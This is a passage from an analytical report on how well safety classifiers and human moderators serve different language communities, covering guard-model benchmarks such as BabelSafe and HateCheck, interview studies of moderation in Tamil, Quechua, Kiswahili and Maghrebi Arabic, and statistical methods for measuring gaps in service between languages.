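Much of the fall probably comes from a difference in what counts as harm. PolyGuardPrompts consists largely of requests for a chatbot's help. The English collection behind RTP-LX consists of fragments of web text for a language model to continue, and a fragment can be insulting without asking for anything dangerous. Qwen3Guard flagged 48% of the harmful RTP-LX prompts as "controversial", a less serious label than "unsafe", compared with 12% of the harmful prompts in PolyGuardPrompts. Counting "controversial" as unsafe catches most of the prompts it missed but raises the false-positive rate from 3% to 29%.

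Some models score higher on RTP-LX than on PolyGuardPrompts. In *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), PolyGuard's F1 score rose from 0.89 on PolyGuardPrompts to 0.96 on RTP-LX, and that of a multilingual guard model from Nvidia rose from 0.80 to 0.97. The two teams obtained almost the same F1 score for Llama Guard 3 on PolyGuardPrompts (0.72 and 0.73) but very different scores on RTP-LX (0.45 and 0.64). They may have selected or labelled the RTP-LX prompts differently, so part of the drop on RTP-LX could depend on how a team prepares the data.

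Bai and colleagues attribute the low recall to guard models flagging too little outside English. But they did not publish results for each language, and a model that missed just as many English prompts would produce the same average.

F1 is also a poor guide to performance on RTP-LX. About 75% of the prompts that Bai and colleagues used are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.86, the same as Qwen3Guard with "controversial" counted as unsafe. Granite Guardian scored 0.88 but flagged 61% of the harmless prompts.

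### A benchmark built from AI regulations

Zhao and colleagues wanted a benchmark that did not depend on translation or on one general list of harms. They built BabelSafe, published in May 2026, in three steps:

1. They collected 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI from 13 countries, including the European Union's AI Act and a proposed Brazilian law. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from each document in its original language.
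2. Language models wrote requests that broke each rule and similar requests that did not, directly in the target language. The simpler requests were direct. Others resembled routine professional enquiries and mentioned local institutions.
3. Five language models labelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. In a check by native speakers, individual answers matched the labels 88% of the time for the direct requests and 83% for the professional ones.

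| Guard model | Direct requests: recall | Direct requests: false-positive rate | Professional requests: recall | Professional requests: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 30% | 4% | 16% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
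| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, shown the rule | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| BabelGuard-7B, shown the rule | 99% | 6% | 97% | 19% |

Many of the rules concern duties that guard models do not usually cover, such as labelling AI-generated content or keeping a person in charge of an AI system. These figures therefore don't mean that Qwen3Guard misses 96% of the danger in professionally worded messages. The researchers also gave the relevant rule only to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model designed to apply a written policy, and to their own model, BabelGuard, which they had also trained on BabelSafe.

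The researchers also left a tenth of the rules out of BabelGuard's initial training and tested it on requests that involved them. It caught 56% of the harmful professional requests without the rule and 72% with the rule in its instructions. The language of the requests was the same in both cases, so many of the misses came from not knowing the rule.

Zhao and colleagues broke down results by language only for BabelGuard. Its F1 score on the professional requests ranged from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese, with Arabic at 0.90. This suggests that coverage differs little between these languages. However, language models wrote both the training and the test requests, so BabelGuard could share a weakness of the large Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, which handled translated Arabic much better than sentences written by native speakers.

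The benchmark's 13 language settings are Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, Canadian French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. None of these languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the Americas, so the benchmark provides little evidence about under-served languages.

### Examples from native speakers

Aya Red-teaming, a human-annotated benchmark, contains 987 harmful prompts in eight languages, each labeled as a global harm or one specific to a place. *AprielGuard* reports that Llama Guard 2 caught 64% of these prompts and Llama Guard 3 62%, but the newer Llama Guard 4 caught only 44%. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 76%, or 94% if prompts it rated "controversial" are counted as unsafe.

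Llama Guard 4 caught 97% of the prompts in a separate test of severe risks, so a newer model can score high on one benchmark and still do badly on multilingual prompts. The Aya figures average all eight languages, so they can't show whether under-served languages are covered less well than others. They also can't show a false-positive rate, because the collection has no harmless prompts.

ServiceNow tested its AprielGuard model in other languages by machine-translating English benchmarks into Japanese and seven varieties of European languages, including Canadian French and Brazilian Portuguese. The model scored about as well as in English, except for a slight drop in Japanese. The company said good multilingual benchmarks were scarce.

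Some hate speech datasets exist for under-served languages. SEAHateCheck (2026) provides functional tests for hate speech in low-resource Southeast Asian languages. A functional test checks one skill at a time, such as distinguishing a slur used as an attack from one quoted to reject it. AfriHate (2025) is a collection of hate speech in African languages. Native speakers wrote or labelled the examples in both. None of the three guard-model comparisons described here uses either collection.

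### Global rules and local rules

Social media companies do not usually publish their classifiers' error rates for each language, so outsiders have to assess coverage of under-served languages in other ways. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, spent 18 months studying moderation in four languages. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results.

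| Language | Speakers (estimate) | Countries studied |
|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | 100 million | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia |
| Kiswahili (Swahili) | 80 million | Kenya, Tanzania |
| Tamil | 80 million | India, Sri Lanka |
| Quechua | 10 million | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia |

The team interviewed users, moderators, campaigners and company staff, talked with language-technology experts, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users online. Partner organisations in Tunisia, Kenya, India and Peru helped find participants and checked the researchers' interpretations. Companies discourage moderators from talking about their work, so those who agreed may not be typical.

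The team found three approaches to setting the rules:

| Approach | Examples | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Meta, X, YouTube | Nearly the same rules apply everywhere | The rules can miss local forms of abuse |
| Local | TikTok, Reddit, ShareChat | Some rules vary by country or region | The rules can silence people who challenge local norms |
| Multi-country | JamiiForums, a Tanzanian forum | Rules and moderators fit each country | It is hard to do on a large scale |

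Platforms' global rules often start from American law and norms, although company representatives said that these rules treat everyone equally and make it harder for governments to demand special treatment. Tamil speakers said that platforms left caste-based harassment online because American policies didn't list caste as a characteristic that abusers target. A classifier that understood Tamil perfectly would still allow this harassment if it followed those policies.

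The rules can also have gaps in their vocabulary. Former Quechua moderators worked from policies that the company had translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They said they had left some harmful posts online because the posts used Quechua terms with no Spanish equivalent, so they broke no clear rule. The moderators understood the terms, but the posts stayed up, just as they could if a keyword lexicon lacked those terms.

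Local rules can be very specific. TikTok allowed Kenyan users to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such posts from Tanzania. It removed a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country, but not if it came from Tunisia. Moderators told the researchers that they often forgot which interpretation applied where. Local rules can also suppress posts about women's rights or LGBTQ issues where these challenge accepted norms.

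JamiiForums, which has about three million users, relies mainly on human moderators who know the country a post comes from. Larger platforms might find it hard to recruit enough moderators to do the same.

### Who reviews which dialect?

Under both global and local rules, companies often assume that a moderator who speaks one variety of a language can judge all of them. A Tunisian moderator might have to review posts from the Gulf, in a dialect and context they know less well. Companies that supply Kiswahili moderators mostly hire Kenyans, because they have offices in Kenya and hiring locally avoids visa problems. Only a few Tanzanians do this work, although Tanzania has the most Kiswahili speakers.

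Quechua is a group of languages, some very different from one another, and spelling varies even within one dialect. Yet some large companies rely on a few Quechua speakers to review all Quechua content. One major platform first hired moderators who spoke Indigenous languages only a few years ago, and researchers could not find out who had reviewed Quechua posts before then.

Some moderators see only translations of the posts they review. In the Tamil study, they had to review posts machine-translated into English without knowing the original language. Another company translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. If a program mistranslates a threat, the moderator has no way to notice.

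Moderators said they had to handle 700 to 1,000 items a day or their pay would suffer. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 30 to 40 seconds for each item, which makes careful checking harder. Their training usually lasted two weeks and drew mainly on Western examples. Some moderators also label data for automated systems, so their mistakes can end up in a classifier's training data.

### What users experienced

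The survey asked people whether a platform had ever removed or restricted their posts, and whether they were worried about hate speech.

| Language | Posts removed or restricted | Worried about hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 58% | 82% |
| Quechua | 42% | 77% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41% | 77% |
| Kiswahili | 22% | 76% |

Some of the removed posts probably did break the rules, so these figures are not error rates. The low figure for Kiswahili could mean that platforms made fewer false alarms, or that they checked fewer posts. The survey had only about 110 to 160 participants per language and no comparison group of English speakers, so it cannot measure whether platforms serve English speakers better.

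One interviewee described repeatedly reporting a harassing post, which the platform left online. When the interviewee shared screenshots of the abuse, the platform removed the screenshots. If this account is accurate, the platform missed the original abuse and then raised a false alarm over the same words.

LGBTQ Tamil speakers and people from historically oppressed castes said platforms left well-known Tamil slurs online but quickly removed words with similar meanings in other languages. About two thirds of participants had reported posts they thought broke the rules. Tamil speakers were the most likely to say platforms had ignored them, while Kiswahili speakers described better results.

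Moderation failures can do much more harm during a conflict. Elswah and colleagues name the genocide in Myanmar and the atrocities in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, among the cases where such failures led to violence. Their studies covered neither country, and poor moderation was only one of several causes.

### Causes beyond scarce data

Companies told the CDT researchers that automated tools for under-served languages are expensive to build because training data is scarce. In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) looked for other causes. They interviewed 22 people who build language models or detect harmful content, most of them specialists in one of the same four languages. Twelve worked at universities, and four worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

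Several participants blamed companies' priorities. One former Meta employee said that the safety team put the United States first because most of the company's revenue came from Western markets. According to a 2021 report cited in the study, Meta spent 87% of its global budget against misinformation on the United States, where about 10% of its users live. That figure is several years old and does not cover hate speech, but it fits the employee's account.

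Companies also control much of the data. Meta, X and Reddit have closed or restricted the tools that researchers once used to collect posts, and TikTok offers its data service only to researchers in the United States and Europe. Without recent posts, researchers can't track how hateful language changes. A Tanzanian professor gave an example from Kenya. During the violence around the 2007 election, people spread hatred with the word "madoadoa" ("spots"), but in 2022 they used a phrase from a popular song instead.

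Some companies make up for missing language data with outdated sources. One industry employee said their company had so little Maghrebi data that it used an old Arabic dictionary. Quechua specialists criticised the use of old Bible translations and colonial-era texts. Kenyan researchers said Google Translate favoured an outdated form of Sheng, a fast-changing mixture of Swahili and English.

Finding the right people to label posts is also difficult. One company asked Kenyan moderators to label posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand. It tried to send posts to people with the right skills, but its language-detection software often failed. Such software also confuses Tamil–English posts with mixtures of English and other Indian languages, and data-collection tools often record romanised text as English.

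Labels can be wrong even when the annotators speak the language. Tamil researchers worked with activists and women who had experienced harassment as annotators. They recognised "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burqa, and noticed that "you are my sweetheart" could be part of a harassment campaign. The researchers said that the gig workers that companies hire, mostly men, would probably label the second phrase harmless. Common training methods also reduce disagreements between annotators to a single label, even though a word can be neutral in one region and offensive in another.

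Researchers with little money often use an existing toxicity classifier to choose which posts people should label. One Swahili specialist said that Perspective API scored words by American standards and missed that calling someone "dawg", which is friendly in the United States, is disrespectful in Kenya. Shahid and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that Perspective underestimates toxicity in Swahili and Hindi. As with TWGuard, annotators may never see the insults that Perspective misses.

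Some programs process text in ways that suit English better than other languages. A stemmer, for example, reduces words to their roots, so "beautiful" and "beautify" both become "beauty". One Tamil stemmer wrongly reduced a word for nipples that is common in sexual harassment to a root meaning "sprout", and the classifier missed the harassment. Guard models based on large language models do not normally use stemmers, so this problem mainly affects older classifiers.

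The way a tokeniser splits words can affect how well a classifier handles a language. In Quechua, "rimanqakuma" means "they will definitely speak", with separate parts for speaking, the future and emphasis. A linguist cited by Shahid and colleagues said that splitting such words at their grammatical boundaries had greatly improved results, but they give no measurements, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Experiments with English dialects found that word splitting had only small effects, but English words rarely contain so many meaningful parts.

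Most of these causes lead to too little data or poor data, so they help explain the shortage more than they offer an alternative explanation. But they suggest different remedies. For example, machine-translating another million English examples would not help a company learn which Sheng words are current, but giving local researchers access to recent posts might.

### What each kind of evidence can show

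Interviews can reveal harms that benchmark designers did not think of. If a benchmark follows a policy that omits caste, it will not count a classifier's failure to flag caste-based harassment as a miss. Interviews can also uncover causes that test scores for Tamil or "Arabic" do not show, such as a stemmer that confused two Tamil words or a Tunisian moderator judging posts from the Gulf.

But interviews cannot establish how often something happens. Users don't see most of the harmful posts that a platform removes, so they notice its failures more easily than its successes. They also can't tell whether a classifier, a person or nobody checked a post. Among Tamil speakers who had lost posts, about two thirds thought the platform wanted to silence them. This is good evidence that they distrust the platform, but weak evidence of its motives. The two interview studies also share a researcher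 and cover the same languages, so they are not fully independent.

Researchers can use benchmarks to count errors, compare models on the same messages, and correct false assumptions, such as the idea that a newer guard model must be better than an older one. But the benchmarks described here mostly test models that anyone can download or pay to use, not the private systems that moderate TikTok or Facebook. They also leave out human reviewers, whose mistakes affect users just as much.

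### Meta's shift to AI moderation

The lack of public figures matters more now because Meta began moving moderation from human reviewers to AI systems in 2026. In November, employees told the Guardian that these systems struggle outside English. Meta says the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

Both sides could be right, because an average can improve while results for some languages get worse. Suppose Meta makes a million decisions, 900,000 of them in well-served languages and 100,000 in under-served ones.

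| Invented figures | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Well-served languages (900,000 decisions) | 90,000 (10%) | 63,000 (7%) |
| Under-served languages (100,000 decisions) | 10,000 (10%) | 24,000 (24%) |
| All languages | 100,000 | 87,000 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but its mistakes in under-served languages more than double. The 10% increase in violations found could come entirely from well-served languages.

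The AI may also do better than people in some under-served languages. The CDT studies describe reviewers who had to judge unfamiliar dialects or machine translations in less than a minute, so a classifier could make fewer mistakes than they did and still miss a lot. To settle the dispute for Tamil or Quechua, Meta would need to publish the misses and false alarms of its reviewers and AI on the same posts in that language.

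## How can coverage across language communities be measured?

Error rates for each language community mean little if the test messages are unlike real ones, or if there are too few to tell a real difference in service between communities from chance. A fair comparison also depends on where the messages come from and who labels them.

### Four sources of test messages

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
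|---|---|---|
| Translated prompts | Whether a classifier handles the same content in many languages | They contain few local expressions |
| Paired rewrites | Whether a change of wording changes the verdict | The new wording may be unnatural or alter the meaning |
| Sentences by native speakers | Which kinds of message a classifier gets wrong | They don't show how common each kind is |
| Random samples of real messages | How often a classifier errs in use | Harm is rare, so labelling is expensive |

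Translated prompts are the cheapest way to measure coverage, and they keep the content the same in every language. But a good score on them can mislead. Two guard models handled prompts translated into Arabic almost as well as English ones, yet did little better than guessing on hate speech that Arabic speakers had written.

Paired rewrites are the best way to isolate the effect of wording. Suppose researchers write 200 emergencies in both standard English and a dialect, and a triage classifier gives these results:

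| Invented figures | Dialect version flagged | Dialect version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version flagged | 158 | 18 |
| Standard version missed | 4 | 20 |

The classifier misses 24 standard messages (12%) and 38 dialect ones (19%). Its verdict changes in 22 pairs (11%). In 18 of these it misses only the dialect message, and in four it misses only the standard one, so the miss rate is seven percentage points higher for dialect. The percentages that Di Bonaventura and colleagues published for new words are shares of changed verdicts, like the 11%, not differences in miss rate.

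If wording made no consistent difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur less than once in 200 tries. Researchers also need a control, such as the matched typing errors in the test of image filters, to check that the classifier isn't just reacting to any small edit.

### Sentences written by native speakers

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) adapted functional testing from software engineering for *HateCheck*. To decide which abilities to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried that systems flag people who quote hateful posts to criticise them, so *HateCheck* includes a test for this error.

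HateCheck has 18 tests for different kinds of hate and 11 for harmless sentences that resemble it, such as "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Most sentences come from templates into which the researchers inserted the names of seven groups in turn, to test whether a classifier protects them equally. Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 sentences, and the researchers then removed 173 that were disputed or came from disputed templates.

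The tests revealed problems that did not show up in ordinary test data. Two BERT classifiers had average F1 scores of about 70 on tweets like those in their training data, but they wrongly labelled almost 90% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful. One of them classified only 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69–74% for the other six groups.

A good result is less informative, because it shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. HateCheck also leaves out anything that depends on the rest of a conversation, and it excludes jokes because people disagree about which ones are hateful.

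*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), commissioned by Jigsaw, extended the method to ten more languages. Native-speaking experts adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally, and chose groups that mattered locally. Only the Hindi suite covers lower-caste people, for example. In the Arabic suite, the researchers' own classifier caught 61% of the hateful sentences written in Arabizi (Arabic in Latin characters) and 86% of those that used accepted alternative spellings in Arabic script.

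The classifier's F1 score on hateful sentences varied by less than eight points between languages. On harmless sentences it ranged from 61.1 in Mandarin to 37.7 in Hindi, so comparing only the scores on hateful sentences would have missed most of the difference. However, the Hindi sentences may simply be harder to classify.

### Random samples of real messages

Test suites can't show how often a classifier errs in everyday use, because the people who build them choose how many sentences of each kind to include. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead sampled at random from all the tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million. It drew 20,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English. Three people labelled each sampled tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful.

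The researchers measured the average precision of publicly available classifiers. This score is high when most of the messages a classifier ranks as most likely to be hateful are in fact hateful. The scores averaged 87.2% on HateCheck and its multilingual version, but 9.4% on the real tweets.

Much of this fall occurs because hate is rare in the tweets. A program that ranked messages at random would score about 70% on HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful, and about 0.7% on the tweets. The result therefore shows that moderators would face far more false alarms than HateCheck scores suggest, but not how much worse the models are at separating hateful tweets from harmless ones.

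Comparisons between communities have the same problem. The best score was 42.9% for India and 9.1% for Kenya, but hate was roughly ten times as common in the Indian sample, so Kenyan users may not be worse served.

A fairer comparison is the share of hate that moderators would find if they checked the same proportion of messages in each sample. By checking the highest-scoring 10% of tweets, they would find 70–90% of the hate in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. The best available model for Turkish was Perspective API, which did not officially support the language.

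Random samples can also reveal harms that test suites omit. In the German sample, 66% of the hate targeted people for their politics, which HateCheck's definition of hate leaves out. But the sample covers one platform on one day. Software sorted the tweets by language and estimated where users lived, so it probably put some mixed or romanised tweets in the wrong sample.

### Two measures of vocabulary coverage

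Developers can also measure how much of a community's vocabulary a classifier recognises. They start with a list of terms that people in the community use for a danger, and count how often each term occurs in real messages. Two measures are useful:

share of terms = distinct terms recognised ÷ all distinct terms

share of uses = uses of recognised terms ÷ uses of all terms

Suppose patients describe breathlessness in ten ways:

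| Phrase (invented figures) | Uses | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|
| "can't breathe" | 400 | Yes |
| "short of breath" | 250 | Yes |
| "out of breath" | 120 | Yes |
| "breathless" | 80 | Yes |
| "can't get my breath" | 50 | No |
| "puffed out" | 35 | No |
| "short-winded" | 25 | No |
| "gasping" | 20 | No |
| "peching" (Scots) | 12 | No |
| "blowing hard" | 8 | No |

The classifier recognises four of the ten phrases, so its share of terms is 40%. Those four make up 850 of the 1,000 uses, so its share of uses is 85%. The share of uses better indicates how many messages the gaps affect, but the share of terms shows that most of the less common expressions are missing.

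Even the share of uses recognised can hide a badly served community. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 uses came from older Scottish patients, and the classifier didn't recognise 60 of them. If it recognised 90% of everyone else's uses, its overall share would be 85%, although its share for these patients would be only 40%. Developers therefore need to calculate the share separately for each community.

In real data, the share of distinct terms covered and the share of occurrences covered sometimes differ greatly and sometimes hardly at all. *Determining correspondences between high-frequency MedDRA concepts and SNOMED* examined 850,000 records of why patients had taken a drug, from an American database of side effects. Of the 5,540 distinct terms, 834, or about 15%, accounted for over 95% of the records. A vocabulary with only those terms would seem almost complete when measured by occurrences and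 very incomplete when measured by distinct terms. By contrast, the open-access consumer vocabulary covered 66% of the distinct concepts behind abbreviations in a set of clinical notes, and 69% of their occurrences, according to *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts*.

A vocabulary can also contain an idea but lack the word that people use for it. Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Thai User Interface Terminology*, cite an evaluation in which the Swedish translation of SNOMED CT covered 87% of the concepts in the source material but only 47% of the terms. In their own study, they matched 98% of 2,054 terms from Thai medical records to a SNOMED CT concept. But they had chosen the terms partly because clinicians used them often, so the figure doesn't show how well SNOMED CT covers rare expressions or patients' own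 words.

Developers can check whether a keyword lexicon contains a term, but to test a learned model they need pairs of messages that differ only in the term used. They could count "short-winded" as recognised if the model flags nearly as many emergencies described with that phrase as with "short of breath". A model with high coverage can still make bad decisions, because judging danger takes more than recognising phrases.

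### A protocol for comparing communities

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues proposed a protocol that combines several of these ideas:

1. Native speakers write or check the test messages for each language or dialect. The messages include mixed languages and romanised text where people write that way.
2. Each harmful message has a harmless counterpart with wording as similar as possible, such as the same request from a stranger and from a parent.
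3. Some harmful messages contain no slurs or other telltale words, and evaluators report the results for these separately.
4. For each community, evaluators report the miss rate, the false-positive rate and the number of messages behind each. They also compare the classifier's AUC with the accuracy of native speakers who labelled the same messages.
5. Evaluators report the service gap for both error rates as a main result, at one stated threshold, together with the gap that chance alone would produce.

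The protocol also asks evaluators to explain who labelled the messages and how they settled disagreements. Evaluators should keep the messages out of training data and replace them regularly. HateCheck has been public for years, so some newer models may have learned from its sentences.

Comparing a classifier with native speakers helps when one language's test is harder than another's. A classifier meets the standard in a language if its AUC is not reliably lower than the balanced accuracy of individual annotators. If the Hindi sentences are unusually difficult, the annotators will make more mistakes too, which lowers the standard for the classifier.

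But annotators can also make mistakes for other reasons, such as ignoring the guidelines. In the French suite, they labelled 55% of the harmless look-alikes as hateful, and their balanced accuracy was only 0.70. Three of the four passes in the five-system test were in French, which reflects the quality of the labels more than that of the classifiers. The English standard was the highest, at 0.99, partly because HateCheck had already removed disputed sentences.

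### Why a gap appears by chance

Even a classifier that serves every community equally will seem to serve some better than others. Suppose its true miss rate is 10% in ten communities, and evaluators test it on 100 harmful messages from each. It might miss 6 in one community and 15 in another by chance. The service gap compares only the best and worst results, so it picks out the ones that chance has distorted most.

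Sabadin and colleagues simulated this situation 20,000 times for each combination of communities and messages. The table shows the average observed gap in percentage points, although the true gap was always zero.

| Communities compared | 100 messages each | 200 messages each | 400 messages each | 800 messages each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
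| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

A simple formula gives almost the same numbers. For a true error rate *p* and *n* messages, the standard deviation of a measured rate, which describes its typical chance variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 100, the standard deviation is 0.03, or three percentage points. The highest of ten random results is on average about 3.08 standard deviations above the lowest, so the expected gap is about 9.2 points. With 400 messages per community, the standard deviation halves to 1.5 points and the expected gap to about 4.6. Halving the gap again would take 1,600 messages per community.

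Chance also exaggerates the problems of whichever community scores worst. Its result probably reflects both a real disadvantage and bad luck, so its error rate will often be lower in a second test. Evaluators should retest the classifier on new messages from that community before judging how badly it serves them.

### Shuffling the results

A permutation test shows whether a gap is larger than chance would normally produce. To test a gap in miss rates, evaluators can follow these steps:

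1. Record whether the classifier caught or missed each harmful message, and calculate the service gap.
2. Shuffle these outcomes randomly among the communities, keeping the number of messages in each community the same, and calculate the gap again.
3. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times.

The average gap after shuffling is the gap we would expect if the classifier had the same miss rate in every community. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the observed one. For example, suppose the observed gap is 12 points among ten communities with 100 messages each and an overall miss rate of 10%. Shuffling would give an average gap of 9.2 points, and a gap of 12 or more in over a tenth of shuffles, so the observed gap is weak evidence that the classifier serves any community worse.

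The large Qwen3Guard's gap in missed implicit hate was 68.6 points, well above the 23.5 expected, so it passed this test. Its gap in false positives was 11.2 points, slightly below the 11.6 expected.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, warn that a careless permutation test can find unfairness where there is none. One community's sample may contain many more harmful messages than another's, and shuffling harmful and harmless messages together would confuse this difference with a difference in how well the classifier works for each community. Evaluators should therefore shuffle only the harmful messages when comparing miss rates, and only the harmless ones when comparing false-positive rates. To compare AUCs, they should also divide each difference by an estimate of its sampling error, because AUC estimates vary more in some communities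 than in others.

Sentences from the same template also need to stay together, because a classifier that misses one will probably miss the others. Sabadin and colleagues found that for implicit hate, where each language's 140 sentences came from about 20 templates, the expected gap was about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent sentences. By the formula above, the 140 sentences were equivalent to only about 50 independent ones.

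### Why the usual bootstrap fails

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw messages at random from their test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until they have a new set of the same size. They recalculate the result on the new set, repeat the whole process many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap works badly for service gaps because the original test set already contains differences due to chance. Resampling keeps these differences as if they were real and adds a second round of random variation. The gap, measured as the best result minus the worst, also can't be negative, so the bootstrap's range almost never reaches zero. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, the range never included the true gap when it was zero, and included it only 64–76% of the time when it was 10 points, instead of the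 intended 95%.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the problem affects many common measures of unequal performance. All six measures it examined, including the difference between the best- and worst-performing groups, exaggerated the true differences.

For the variance, which measures how far all the groups' results are spread around their average, they could calculate the exaggeration exactly:

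expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example of ten equally served communities with 100 messages each, the true variance is zero. Evaluators would still observe an average variance of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100 = 0.0009, which comes from sampling. Subtracting this sampling variance corrects the estimate. A bootstrap adds about the same amount again, so Lum and colleagues subtract almost twice as much from each bootstrap result.

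They tested this "double correction" on 100 simulated groups with 50 cases each. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

| Method | Groups truly equal | Groups truly different |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 15% |
| Sampling variance subtracted once | 0% | 68% |
| Double correction | 99.7% | 95% |

The correction can change a conclusion. For a model that predicted incomes from American census records, the uncorrected intervals suggested that recall differed by age and by race. The corrected intervals included zero, so the data could not rule out equal recall.

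The service gap is easier to understand than a variance, and it shows which community is worst served. But it leaves out every community between the two extremes, so evaluators comparing many communities could report both measures.

### How many messages are enough?

Each error rate needs its own interval. Suppose a classifier misses 30 of 200 harmful messages, or 15%. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when a rate is low or the sample is small:

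(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.15, *n* is 200, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre is 15.7% and the margin is 4.9 points, so the interval runs from 10.7% to 20.6%. The true miss rate could plausibly be at either end, and the upper end is almost twice the lower.

With 3 misses in 20 messages, the rate is also 15%, but the interval runs from 5% to 36%. Even if the classifier missed none of the 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 16%. A claim that a classifier "missed no emergencies" in a language therefore means little without the number of messages tested.

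Detecting a difference between communities takes more messages than many evaluations have. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of harmful messages in every community except one, where it misses 20%. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that evaluators need about 200 messages per community for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the classifier misses 15% in that community instead, they need about 800. These numbers are nearly the same for any number of communities from five to twenty.

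The requirement applies separately to each kind of error and each kind of harm. Testing ten communities with 200 harmful and 200 harmless messages each takes 4,000 messages. Testing separately for suicidal thoughts, abuse and medical emergencies would take 12,000. More are needed if several messages come from the same template or person.

### Rare harms

A random sample of real messages contains very few harmful ones. At the 0.7% average in HateDay, researchers would have to label almost 29,000 tweets to find 200 hateful ones. The 20,000 Kenyan tweets contained only 31 hateful ones, so finding 200 would require labeling about 129,000. If a classifier missed 15 of the 31, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from 32% to 65%.

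Labelling the flagged messages more heavily than the others reduces the work. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages and its classifier flags 1,000. Staff label all of these and find 150 harmful messages. They then label 5,000 of the other 99,000 at random and find 10 more. Each of the 10 represents about 20 unflagged messages, so the classifier probably missed about 198:

estimated miss rate = 198 ÷ (198 + 150) ≈ 57%

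The estimate depends heavily on those 10 messages, and the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 42% to 71%. But if staff had labelled only the flagged messages, they would have found none of the misses. The random part of the sample has to include messages with very low scores, because the classifier may give such scores to danger expressed in unfamiliar words.

Writing 200 test sentences about a rare harm takes less work than finding 200 examples in a random sample. Test sentences can show whether a classifier recognises a local expression for suicide, but not how many callers use it. Evaluators who want to know both need written sentences and a random sample.

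### Disputed labels

Error rates also depend on who decides what is harmful. In HateDay, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets were clearly harmless, so agreement on the hateful ones could have been much lower. The classifiers were more likely to miss hateful tweets when one annotator had disagreed. Some of these tweets may have been unclear enough that not flagging them was reasonable.

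Removing disputed messages, as HateCheck did, makes the error rates easier to interpret but the test less realistic. It can also hide a problem if annotators disagree because only some of them know a local expression. Multilingual HateCheck kept every sentence, because its experts concluded that most disagreements came from annotators who had not followed the guidelines. It also published each annotator's label, so others can repeat the analysis with and without the disputed sentences.

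Majority votes among annotators can also hide errors that affect minorities within a language. If two annotators from the capital outvote one who speaks a regional dialect, the test will count a classifier as correct when it misses an insult in that dialect. Reporting separate results for messages on which the dialect's speakers agree would reveal these errors.

### Communities too small to sample well

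Evaluators sometimes leave out small groups because their results are uncertain. Lum and colleagues warn that this could marginalise these groups further, since nobody then checks how well a system works for them. Combining a small community with a larger one has much the same effect.

The bootstrap is especially unreliable for small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that many resamples of a small group can contain no cases of a given outcome, so the resulting confidence intervals tend to be too narrow and centred on the wrong value. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead uses a Bayesian method when any of the counts is below ten. This method combines the data with an assumption, made beforehand, about which error rates are plausible.

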